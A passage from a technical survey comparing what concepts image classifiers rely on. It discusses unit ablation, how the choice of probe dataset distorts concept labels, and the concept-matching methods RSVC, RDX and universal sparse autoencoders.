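Unit removal does make that connection. Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes in VGG16. Switching off the 20 units most important to a class left the network only 53.0% accurate, on average, at telling that class from the others, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. The important units are quite specific. With only the 20 for "ski resort" left on, accuracy over all classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%.

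*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports similar experiments on AlexNet. Removing a single unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15, while overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%. Without a unit that responded to waterfalls, accuracy on "waterfall" fell by 50 points. Removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

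Bedrooms provide the best evidence that two architectures rely on the same concept. In VGG16, the units most important to "bedroom" included those that respond to beds, people's heads and sofas. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, imperceptibly to a person, so that VGG16 would label it "bedroom". The alteration weakened the responses of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of the units for beds, heads and sofas, though the picture contained no beds, heads or sofas. Together with the removal results from AlexNet, this is fairly good evidence that both networks rely on bed-like features to recognise bedrooms. As with "shoe" for shoe shops, the shared concept is the most obvious object in the scene.

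The drops in accuracy are harder to compare. The VGG16 experiment measured how accurately the network told one class from all the rest, and the AlexNet experiment measured how often the network picked the right label out of 365, so a 15-point drop doesn't mean the same thing in both.

Even with a common measure, the loss from removing one unit would depend on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few units or spread over many. The AlexNet study retrained the network with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the units in each training step. Overall accuracy fell by two points, but removing any one unit did far less damage to individual classes because the network had spread the evidence over many units. Batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations during training that is standard in ResNets, also reduced the damage. A ResNet might therefore lose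 little when one bed-detecting unit is removed and still rely on beds as heavily as AlexNet does. A fairer comparison would remove all the evidence for beds from each network at once.

The same study tested whether the link between concept and class holds across five AlexNets trained on Places from different random starts. Using the units of three copies, the study trained a simple classifier to predict which class's recognition would worsen most if a unit were removed, based only on how well the unit matched each concept. The classifier was right for 38.7% of the units in the other two copies, compared with 0.3% for a uniform guess among 365 classes. So units that match the same concepts often matter most to the same class in separately trained AlexNets. The study ran this test only within AlexNet. Training the classifier on AlexNet's units and testing it on VGG16's would show how far the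 link holds between architectures.

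## How the labelled concept images change the explanation

Zhou and colleagues probed all four of their scene networks with the same dataset, Broden, so the differences between the four explanations can't come from different probe images. Other photographs might still have produced other concepts for each network. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by explaining the same ResNet18, trained on Places365, once with ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and once with Pascal (10,103). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have human labels for objects and parts.

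### One network, two sets of photographs

The simplest method in the study, which the paper calls the Baseline, takes the concepts that people marked in each probe photograph and fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the network's answer. A penalty on the weights keeps the list short. These concepts had the largest weights for three of the ten randomly chosen classes in the paper:

| Scene class | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
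|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The two lists share "bed" for bedrooms, "sky" for corn fields and nothing for hockey arenas.

The Pascal list is weak evidence that the network looks for dogs in corn fields. The Baseline uses only the network's answers, not its activations or weights, so it finds whichever labels tend to accompany the answer "corn field" in one collection. If Pascal's photographs of open fields often include a dog, "dog" can get a positive weight even if the network ignores dogs. Interpretable Basis Decomposition is less exposed to this problem because it takes the class weights from the network. The paper reports no comparison of the two collections for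 that method.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also labelled the network's units with Network Dissection. Of the 123 units that received a label from both ADE20k and Pascal, the main text gives 60 as having very different labels, while the appendix lists 69. Unit 239, for example, is labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some of the 69 disagreements are milder, such as "car" against "bus" or "sea" against "boat".

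Unit 435 was labelled "runway" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, which the paper counts as similar labels. The unit belongs to a different network from VGG16, but it shows that the same detector can get either label depending on the probe photographs. This makes it more plausible that the "airplane" concept in VGG16's explanation of the crosswalk scene is a mislabelling.

Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the units with two very different labels respond to both concepts, and found that only 7 of the 69 passed the usual threshold of 0.04 for both. But this check can miss units that do respond to both, because a rare concept can't score highly. Each unit marks about 0.5% of all positions. If horses cover 0.01% of the positions in a collection, even a unit that marks every horse perfectly scores at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is below the threshold. Unit 239 scored 0.011 for "horse"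 on ADE20k and zero for "pool table" on Pascal, but those scores may be low only because ADE20k has few horses and Pascal has few or no pool tables.

The third test compared concept vectors of the kind used in TCAV for 32 concepts, each present in more than 1% of the photographs. The vectors predicted their concepts well, with an average AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random photograph with the concept above a random one without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their mean cosine was 0.087 (the paper's text gives 0.078, but its table and the 32 values in its appendix give 0.087). The highest cosine was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the lowest was −0.024, for "rock". Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors were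 only a little more alike than random directions.

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect a concept if the evidence for it is spread over several units. Suppose a sofa always raises two units together. A classifier can then detect sofas perfectly from the first unit, with the vector (1, 0), or from the second, with (0, 1), even though the cosine between these vectors is 0. The vector that training produces depends on what else is in the photographs. If dogs also raise the first unit, training on many photographs of dogs will make the classifier rely more on the second. If the class weight vector is (3, 1) and "sofa" is the only concept, the decomposition would give sofa a coefficient of 3 with the first vector and 1 with the second, although the network is the same.

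Interpretable Basis Decomposition may be somewhat steadier than this because it trains on outlined positions instead of whole photographs. The surroundings therefore have less influence, though an activation late in a network still depends on a large area of the image.

### Why the two collections disagree

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections differ in what they contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k (about 100). Their other example is less convincing. "Chair" is a leading concept for "legislative chamber" only with ADE20k, but chairs appear in only slightly more of the ADE20k photographs (16.7%) than the Pascal ones (13.5%).

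So frequency can't fully explain the difference. Pascal's bedroom photographs also tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. This fits the lists above, which include "lamp" and "blind" for ADE20k and "frame" and "bedclothes" for Pascal.

Rarity also makes the measurements less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a margin of error for several of the scores that researchers use to match units or directions with concepts. For AUC, the margin is

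√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) ),

where *n* is the number of probe images, ρ is the share that contain the concept, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger error. With δ = 0.05 and all the photographs in each collection, the margin for "dog" is 0.14 in ADE20k and 0.04 in Pascal, even though ADE20k is almost twice as large. More photographs of the same kind would shrink both margins, but the two collections would still disagree about bedrooms. The formula assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the images one wants to explain, so it doesn't cover a mismatch between collections.

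Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated how well each collection stands in for the training images. They reset the last layer of their ResNet18 and retrained it on the probe photographs to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The original last layer would have matched them all, so the layer's design does not explain the shortfall. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network an explanation can capture. That is reasonable for the Baseline, which has to learn each class from the probe photographs, but less so for Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which needs them only for its concept vectors.

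In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found a more extreme mismatch when they used ADE20k to label the units of a network trained on bird species. The best-matching labels for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an overlap score of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above the threshold, but neither label has anything to do with telling birds apart.

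### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a second objection, this time after testing the concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition chose. They argue that if a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier for it to recognise than bathrooms. To check this, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept and compared its average precision with that of the scene classes, adjusting the scores as if every concept and class were equally common. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. The gap was even larger for birds, with 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for bird classes.

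For ten random scene classes, they then looked at the five concepts with the largest coefficients. Four of these classes appear below, with adjusted average precision in per cent.

| Scene class | Concepts chosen by the decomposition |
|---|---|
| bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| kitchen (33.9) | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
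| art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6), drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
| indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |

Across the ten classes, 36 of the 50 concepts were harder to learn than their class, including every concept for "bathroom" and "kitchen". Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that many such explanations may be wrong, because they regard learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

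The argument depends on three uncertain premises: that the linear classifier's score shows how well the network detects the concept, that a network can't recognise a class better than it recognises the concepts it uses, and that a network can't use a concept on which a linear classifier scores poorly.

The concept and scene scores are not directly comparable as measures of detection. Some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive photographs to learn from, whereas Places365 has on average about 4,900 training photographs per class. Training also adjusted the whole scene network to its classes, while the concept classifiers learned from fixed activations of a different ResNet18, trained on the object classes of ImageNet. According to a footnote, however, using activations from a Places365 network made no significant difference. A low score for "bathtub" may therefore be partly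 due to a shortage of labelled bathtubs.

A network can also recognise a class better than any of the concepts it uses, because it can combine them. Suppose five objects appear in every bathroom and nowhere else, and a network relies only on a detector for each. Each detector fires in 70% of photographs with its object and 20% of those without, and the errors are independent. If the network labels a photograph as a bathroom whenever at least three detectors fire, it will recognise 84% of bathrooms and mislabel only 6% of other rooms.

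As for poorly readable concepts, the last layer of a ResNet adds up evidence linearly, so it can't give toilets a separate weight if no direction in the activations separates them. But an earlier layer may already have merged toilets with something else. Imagine a unit that fires for either a toilet or a bathtub, where the two are equally common and never share a photograph. A classifier that reads "toilet" from this unit would be wrong half the times it fires. If the unit has a positive weight for "bathroom", though, removing the toilet from a photograph lowers the score. By the definition used here, the network relies on toilets, even though a linear classifier reads them poorly. ("Bathroom fixture" would be a better name for what the unit detects.)

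Paintings may be a real example of this. They scored 10.5% against 27.4% for "art gallery", so they fail the learnability test. But in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' deletion experiment, most art gallery images still contained a painting when reduced to the minimum that was still recognisable. "Binder" passes the test easily, although it is a much less plausible sign of an art gallery.

The low scores still matter, because the coefficient of a rough detector called "toilet" or "sculpture" may partly reflect other things. They are a reason to doubt the detector's name, but not enough to conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

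### What this means for comparing networks

Using the same probe dataset for every network is better than using a different one for each, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose networks A and B rely equally on price tags inside shoe shops, but the probe dataset shows price tags only on outdoor market stalls. In A, price tags activate the same unit indoors and outdoors, while in B, outdoor price tags activate a different unit, which has no weight for "shoe shop". "Price tag" will then appear in A's explanation but not in B's, although both networks use it in shops. Adding photographs of shop interiors with price tags to the probe dataset would remove the difference.

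It would help to repeat a comparison with a second probe dataset and keep only the differences that appear both times. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained only one scene network, so their results don't show how many differences between networks would appear with both datasets. If changing the photographs altered every network's explanation in the same way, the differences between networks could stay the same even though each explanation changed.

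Whichever photographs are used, an explanation can only include concepts on the labelled list, a limit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes. La Rosa and Gilpin found an example in a ResNet18 trained on Places365. One unit seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but ADE20k's list has no such concept, so the method labelled the unit "trade name". When they added the missing concepts, the explanation included them and overlapped more with the unit's active regions.

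In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, evidence for a concept missing from the dictionary ends up either in the residual or under a related name. Two networks that both use shop windows might therefore get "trade name" in one explanation and "glass" in the other, even if they used the same evidence, because the dictionary has no label for shop windows. The "check-in desk" in AlexNet's explanation for shoe shops may be a substitute of this kind.

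### Remedies and automatic labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe photographs that resemble the training photographs, concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The limit comes from a study with 125 online participants, who spotted 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check but only 56.8% when they had 32. It makes explanations easier to read but networks harder to compare, since one concept can more easily displace another in a shorter list.

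The learnability rule would discard all five concepts listed for bathrooms and kitchens. For the indoor store, it would keep only "shanties". The argument behind the rule is weak, so the rule seems more useful as a warning about unreliable labels than as a filter.

Matching the photographs is the most promising of the three, but few suitable collections exist. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) describes concept annotation as costly and subjective. Researchers have therefore begun to label concepts with vision-language models, which connect images with text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. A model can score how well an image matches a concept's name, draw boxes around objects the user names, or answer yes-or-no questions about whether a concept is present.

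La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human outlines with a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to one of the concepts on a list the user writes. They then labelled each of 512 units in the scene-trained ResNet18 with the combination of up to three concepts that best overlapped its active regions, giving each unit a separate label for each of five ranges of activation strength. In the strongest range, the average overlap was 0.079 with automatic outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Although these averages were similar, only 56% of the labels matched in that range, compared with 91% in one of the weaker ranges. Some mismatches were close, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others were errors, such as storage tanks that the segmentation model labelled as arcade machines.

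Both versions described the same network and photographs. Researchers who labelled one network with human outlines and another with automatic ones could therefore find that nearly half the labels differed, even if the networks were identical. A comparison needs a single labelling method, but the labelling model's mistakes may still affect one network's explanation more than another's.

Automatic labels make it possible to probe a network with photographs like those it was trained on. For the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced ADE20k with bird photographs and a list of bird-related concepts. In a survey of 100 people, the average rating for how many of the concepts were relevant to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 out of 5. This supports the advice to match the photographs to the training data, but the concept list changed too, so the photographs may not explain the whole increase.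 For the scene network, they used ADE20k throughout, and the relevance rating was 3.13 with human outlines and 3.34 with automatic ones.

Labels from vision-language models can also be less stable when the probe images change. Yan and colleagues resampled the probe images 100 times for a ResNet-50 trained on the object classes of ImageNet. The names from Network Dissection changed less than those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to name units and produced labels as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection's outlines help by showing where a concept is. They also propose giving each unit a set of candidate names, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right one. The guarantee holds only if the right concept was on the original list and matches the unit clearly better than the others.

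## Comparing concepts extracted from the networks themselves

A dictionary of named concepts can't reveal evidence that nobody labelled, such as the shop windows missing from ADE20k. Concept extraction instead searches a network's activations for a small number of recurring directions, and a person then works out what each direction stands for by looking at the images that score highest on it. This makes networks harder to compare, because the directions don't come with shared names, such as "shoe", that would link a direction in one network to one in another.

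Studies of this problem have mostly used object and bird classes rather than scenes, so they provide only indirect evidence on the shoe shop question.

### Splitting activations into concepts

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) introduce RSVC, a method that handles one class at a time. To extract a network's concepts for "barbell", they take 100 photographs that the network labelled "barbell", rightly or wrongly, and cut each into 16 patches of 64 × 64 pixels. They enlarge each patch to the size of a full photograph, pass it through the network and record the activation just before the last layer.

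Stacking these activations gives a matrix **A** with one row per patch and one column per unit. The extraction approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

**A** ≈ **UW**.

Each row of **W** is a concept vector. Each row of **U** belongs to one patch and lists how strongly each concept is present in it. (Kondapaneni and colleagues call these strengths "coefficients", but they vary from patch to patch, unlike the class coefficients in Interpretable Basis Decomposition.)

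Suppose three patches from shoe shops have the activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). The concept vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) reproduce all three exactly. The first patch contains only the first concept, the second patch only the second, and the third patch both, so the rows of **U** are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the first patch shows shoes and the second a price tag, a person would name the concepts "shoes" and "price tag".

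Real activations don't split this neatly, and RSVC allows only ten concepts per class and network, so part of **A** remains unexplained. The strengths can't be negative, so a patch can contain a concept or lack it but can't contain its opposite. The concept vectors can have negative entries for vision transformers, but not for ResNets, whose activations at this layer are never negative.

Unlike Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits up the class weight vector, concept extraction splits up the activations. Because it ignores the class weights, it can return a concept that is common in the photographs but has no effect on the class score. For example, with the earlier toy weights for "shoe shop", (1.5, 0, 0.5), the first concept adds 3.5 to the score of the third patch and the second adds nothing.

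### Predicting one network's concepts from another

To compare two networks on a class, RSVC pools the patches from both. It keeps each network's concept vectors fixed and recalculates their strengths on all the pooled patches, which gives every concept a column of strengths over the same patches. If concepts in the two networks respond to the same thing, their columns should rise and fall together. The obvious test is to correlate every column from the first network with every column from the second and keep the best match.

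This direct matching understates the similarity when one network's concept is split in two in the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of a dog's ears and snout, which one extraction might merge into a single concept and another might keep separate. Suppose ears and snouts appear independently and equally often, and the merged concept's strength is the sum of the two. The merged concept then correlates with each separate one at only 1/√2, or 0.71, although both networks encode the same information. With three such parts, the best match would fall to 0.58.

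RSVC therefore gets its main results by fitting a linear regression that predicts the strength of each concept in one network from the other network's full activation. In the dog example, the regression can add the evidence for ears and snouts and reach a correlation of 1 with the merged concept. It can also recover "ears" alone from the network with the merged concept, if that network's units still separate ears from snouts and only the extraction merged them.

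The regression is a lasso, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, so the formula uses few units and is less likely to fit noise. Kondapaneni and colleagues train it on 80 to 3,200 patches per class and test it on photographs from the validation or test set. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. It was usually higher than the score from direct matching, which they treat as a noisy lower bound.

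A high similarity score means that a weighted sum of the second network's activations tracks the concept, but the network may not rely on that concept. A low score is more informative about reliance, because a ResNet's last layer can't give separate weight to a concept that no such sum tracks. But the score can also be low when such a sum exists, if the regression missed it because of the penalty or too few training patches.

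As a check, Kondapaneni and colleagues also predicted each network's concepts from its own activations. These scores were much higher than the scores between networks, so the regression generally works. But in some vision transformers, a few important concepts were hard to predict even from the network's own activations. A low score between networks may therefore mean that the concept is hard to predict from any activations.

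### How much a concept matters to the class

RSVC measures a concept's importance with integrated gradients. It starts with the strengths of all ten concepts at zero and raises them together to their actual values in 30 steps. At each step it measures how fast the network's output for the class changes with each concept's strength. A concept's importance is its average rate across the steps multiplied by its actual strength.

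When the output is a weighted sum of activations, these rates are constant, so a concept's importance is its contribution to the class score. For the third patch in the toy example, this contribution is 3.5 for "shoe" and 0 for "price tag".

Estimates like this can be unreliable when the network was not built to use the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced image classifiers that compute every class score as an exact sum of concept contributions. Deleting concepts in order of importance lowered the score faster when they were ranked by these exact contributions than by existing approximate measures, especially in earlier layers. This is a fairly minor concern for RSVC, which works just before the last layer, where a linear output leaves little to approximate. The main source of error there is probably the part of the activation that the ten concepts leave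 out.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also wanted to know whether a badly predicted concept makes any difference to the answer, so they devised a replacement test:

1. Take the first network's strengths for a set of patches and replace one concept's column with the values predicted from the second network.
2. Multiply by **W** to turn the strengths back into activations, and run these through the first network's last layer.
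3. Repeat with the values predicted from the first network's own activations, and compare the two sets of outputs.

In the toy example, the third patch has a true "shoe" strength of 1. Suppose the regression from the second network predicts 0.4, and the regression from the first network's own activations predicts 0.9. The score is then 1.4 using the second network's prediction and 3.15 using the first network's. An error of any size in "price tag" would not change the score.

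The worse the second network predicted the strengths of important concepts, the more the first network's outputs changed and the more often its label changed. Even poor predictions of the strengths of unimportant concepts had no effect on the outputs.

The test alters only the first network, so it gives evidence that this network relies on the part of the concept that the second can't reproduce. When a concept has high importance and high similarity, the two networks share the information, but the test gives evidence only that the first relies on it. Showing that both do would require removing the matching evidence from both networks and seeing both scores fall.

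### A planted difference

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had created between two models. They trained two copies of ResNet-18 on photographs of North American birds, some of which had a 20 × 20-pixel pink square pasted at a random position. For the first copy, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, and so helped to identify it. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help to identify any of them. Both copies classified about 34% of the test photographs correctly.

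They then compared the two copies on eider photographs that all contained the square. One of the first copy's concepts clearly responded to the square, and its similarity score from the second copy was close to 0. Two of its other concepts, the eider's black and white plumage and the water behind it, had very high scores. So RSVC detected the planted difference and produced no spurious ones for those two concepts.

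The test was easy, because the second copy's training strongly favoured discarding the square. Ordinary training does not favour discarding price tags in this way, and differences between ordinary networks are likely to be partial. The near-zero score still confirms that a concept can disappear from the activations when it is useless for the task, although Hermann and Lampinen found that irrelevant properties often remain readable.

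### Four pairs of networks

The main experiment compared four pairs of networks. In the table, ViT-S is a small vision transformer and ViT-L is a large one. DINO and MAE are two vision transformers of the same size that first learned from unlabelled images, DINO by matching different views of the same picture and MAE by filling in hidden patches. Kondapaneni and colleagues then trained both further to classify birds.

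| Pair | Accuracy | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% | ImageNet, mostly objects |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% | ImageNet, mostly objects |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% | ImageNet, mostly objects |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% each | birds |

Most concepts had medium or high similarity in all four pairs, with the densest clusters above 0.6. The ResNets also had many concepts with low similarity, meaning that one network represented them and the other didn't, but these hardly affected the answer. In every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts were important to one network, but the other predicted them poorly or only moderately well.

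Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between two networks comes from many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, and that a few concepts are specific to one network. If they are right, comparing networks by one striking concept each, such as "price tag" in VGG16, would miss most of the difference.

DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80 in both directions. In the replacement test, though, small drops in similarity changed their outputs about as much as larger drops did in the other pairs. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every pair of networks.

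The number of network-specific concepts also depends on the settings. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the concepts accounted for more of the activations, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. A stronger penalty in the regression also lowered the similarity scores. We therefore can't get a fixed number of unshared concepts from such an analysis, just as we can't from a short list of named concepts. Even two copies of the same architecture don't match perfectly when they are trained with different seeds.

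The comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-S also does not isolate the effect of architecture. Judging by the names of the model files, the transformers were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 was trained only on the 1,000. A concept that only ViT-S has could come from the transformer design or from the extra images.

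### Barbells and strawberries

The "barbell" class is the most detailed example of an unshared concept. One of ResNet-50's concepts responds most strongly to patches showing hands or arms lifting a barbell, and many of these patches also contain the uprights of a squat rack. The concept is important to ResNet-50's "barbell" output, but the regression from ViT-S couldn't predict it well. Its predictions were too low for patches with hands, people and racks, and too high for patches dominated by weight plates.

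Comparing the overestimated and underestimated patches shows the difference between the networks more reliably than comparing their top images. The regression prioritises accuracy on the largest strengths, so both networks can have the same top images even when they differ on the remaining patches. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o one collage of the concept's top patches and another of the overestimated patches. It described the top patches as people exercising and the overestimated patches as mainly gym equipment.

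They infer that ViT-S has no feature for "hands lifting weights", but the evidence shows only that no sparse weighted sum of ViT-S's final activations for small, enlarged patches tracks this particular ResNet-50 concept. ViT-S may represent hands and barbells separately but not their combination. Each patch covers only about 8% of the photograph, so ViT-S may also make better use of the hands when it sees the whole lifter.

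Barbells also show that object classes can have context, much as scenes do. Hands are not part of a barbell but often appear with one, just as a counter often appears in a shoe shop. ResNet-50 seems to have learned to associate hands with barbells, but it is unknown whether ViT-S relies on this association in some other form.

In the "strawberry" example, ViT-S has a concept that ResNet-50 does not share. It responds to strawberries mixed with other fruit, such as grapes, blueberries and kiwi. ResNet-50's activations predicted it very poorly, and the patches where they overestimated it showed only strawberries. The concept was one of the least similar among those whose replacement noticeably changed the outputs, so ViT-S's answer depends on it to some extent.

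Kondapaneni and colleagues' suggestion that ResNet-50 "ignores mixed fruits entirely" seems too strong. ImageNet has separate classes for fruits such as oranges, lemons and bananas, so ResNet-50 must detect at least some of the fruit that appears next to strawberries. More likely, it has no single direction that represents the mixture. The training data could also be the explanation, since ImageNet-21k contains many more kinds of food than the smaller ImageNet set.

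Both examples are hand-picked. They show that a concept one network relies on can be nearly unreadable in another, but not how often this happens. Each ImageNet network has ten extracted concepts for each of 1,000 classes, so every pair of networks involves 20,000 concepts, and some will stand out even if the two networks are very similar.

Kondapaneni and colleagues add that an unshared concept doesn't necessarily make a network less accurate, because there are "many possible correct strategies" for a given image. This fits the second pair, whose networks were about equally accurate.

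RSVC would run on scene networks without modification, and it could pick up evidence that the labelled datasets omit, such as shop windows. Its patches may be a greater handicap for scenes than for objects, because a patch that covers 8% of a bedroom can show a lamp or a pillow but not how the bed, lamp and side table are arranged. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object in general to methods that assume concepts are small or belong to a single class. Without those restrictions, they found concepts that ranged in size from a bicycle helmet to broad areas of wood texture, and some that several classes shared, such as a sports jersey that contributed to both "basketball" and "volleyball".

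### Looking for the differences directly

Extracting concepts from each network separately and then matching them mostly reveals what the networks have in common. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) argue in *Representational Difference Explanations* that this can hide small differences altogether. They trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, and compared an early version that was 94% accurate with the final one, which was 98% accurate. When they factorised the activations of each version into concepts, the top images for the concepts were practically the same. The versions differed on ambiguous digits, which never appear among the top images because their concept strengths are low.

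Their alternative, RDX, doesn't extract concepts from either network. It searches for groups of images that one network treats as similar and the other doesn't. For every image, it ranks all the other images by the distance between their activations, separately in networks A and B. If *a* is the rank of one image as a neighbour of another in A, and *b* is its rank in B, the difference between the networks for that pair is

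*g* = tanh(γ(*a* − *b*) / min(*a*, *b*)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and γ is a setting, usually 0.1. A negative value means that the two images are closer together in A.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. A rank difference of 100 gives *g* ≈ −1 for an image that is the nearest neighbour in A and the 101st in B, but *g* ≈ −0.02 for one that is 500th in A and 600th in B. RDX converts each value into a link of strength exp(−5*g*), which is about 148 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. It then clusters the images by these links and shows the user nine images from each cluster.

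The links may be strong only because A emphasises some visual property more than B does, even though both represent it. RDX can therefore first apply a linear transformation that makes one network's activations as similar as possible to the other's. When two networks were compared on maple photographs, a group of trees in autumn colours stood out before this step but not after it, so both networks represented the autumn colours. This step matters for classifiers because the last layer can also amplify a weak direction by giving it a large weight.

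Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they introduced themselves. In one test, they took a classifier that describes each bird photograph by its scores for 112 human-defined concepts, deleted the score for spotted wings, and compared the shortened descriptions with the full ones. The groups RDX found in the shortened descriptions mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the groups it found in the full descriptions were mostly birds with spotted wings. Factorising the two sets of descriptions separately gave nearly identical results, unrelated to wings.

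They also counted how often two images from the same explanation were closer together in the network the explanation was meant to describe than in the other network. On this measure, RDX beat all the factorisation and clustering methods they tried. RDX was designed to find such pairs, so this result is less impressive than recovering the spotted wings.

RDX was applied to DINO and its successor DINOv2, whose differences were not known in advance. It found that DINOv2 grouped photographs of apes and monkeys mainly by the kind of animal, while DINO had groups for animals behind fencing, animals on grass and distant animals among branches. Although DINO's groups suggest that it depends more on the surroundings, they did almost nothing to stop a classifier from separating the animals. A linear classifier trained on the activations to tell the three ImageNet classes apart was right for 91.8% of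 the images with DINO and 92.1% with DINOv2.

Results for the maple photographs were more mixed. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with a version further trained on iNaturalist images of plants and animals. Four of the five groups specific to the retrained version each contained a single maple species, while none of CLIP's did. On one group, mostly silver maples, a classifier using the retrained version's activations got eight of the nine images right, compared with four using CLIP's. On two other groups, classifiers did reasonably well with either network's activations, even though RDX had identified those groups as differences.

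RDX compares the information in the activations and how each network organises it. It includes no intervention and does not use the class scores, and Kondapaneni and colleagues list the link to classification as an open problem. The user sets the number of groups RDX returns, so that number can't measure how much the networks differ. The two comparisons of existing networks provide little evidence about the effect of architecture, because all four networks are vision transformers and differ mainly in their training.

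### One set of concepts for several networks

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and learns a single set of concepts for several networks at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from that list. The decoder's weights are the concept vectors. This is again a factorisation of the form **A** ≈ **UW**, but with thousands of concepts that apply to all classes.

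In the universal version, each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all the networks share one list of concepts. At each training step, the program picks a network at random, encodes its activations as concept values, and uses those values to reconstruct every network's activations for the same images. It then adds up the errors and adjusts the chosen network's encoder and decoder. Because each concept has to help reconstruct every network's activations, it tends to mean the same thing in all of them, so the concepts don't need to be matched afterwards.

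Thasarathan and colleagues trained one with 6,144 concepts on ImageNet photographs for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text) and ViT, a standard transformer trained to classify ImageNet. The concepts they found include colours, curves, dog faces and auditoriums, which come closest to a scene class. Reconstructions accounted for 77% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in ViT's. A list written from one network's activations could also partly reconstruct the others' activations, which is direct evidence that the networks share information.

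Thasarathan and colleagues measured how widely each concept is shared by counting how often it was active in each network. They summarised the counts as an entropy, which is 1 if a concept is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts had an entropy at or near 1. A second peak lay around 0.6, close to the value for a concept that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third (ln 2/ln 3 = 0.63). Very few concepts had an entropy below 0.2.

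A concept can be active equally often in all three networks but on different image patches. For example, if it is active on 1,000 patches in each network but only 200 of those patches are the same in all three, its entropy is still 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured what share of a concept's active patches were active in all three networks. For roughly the 100 concepts that contributed most to reconstruction, this share was between 50% and 80%. The overall figures were 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT.

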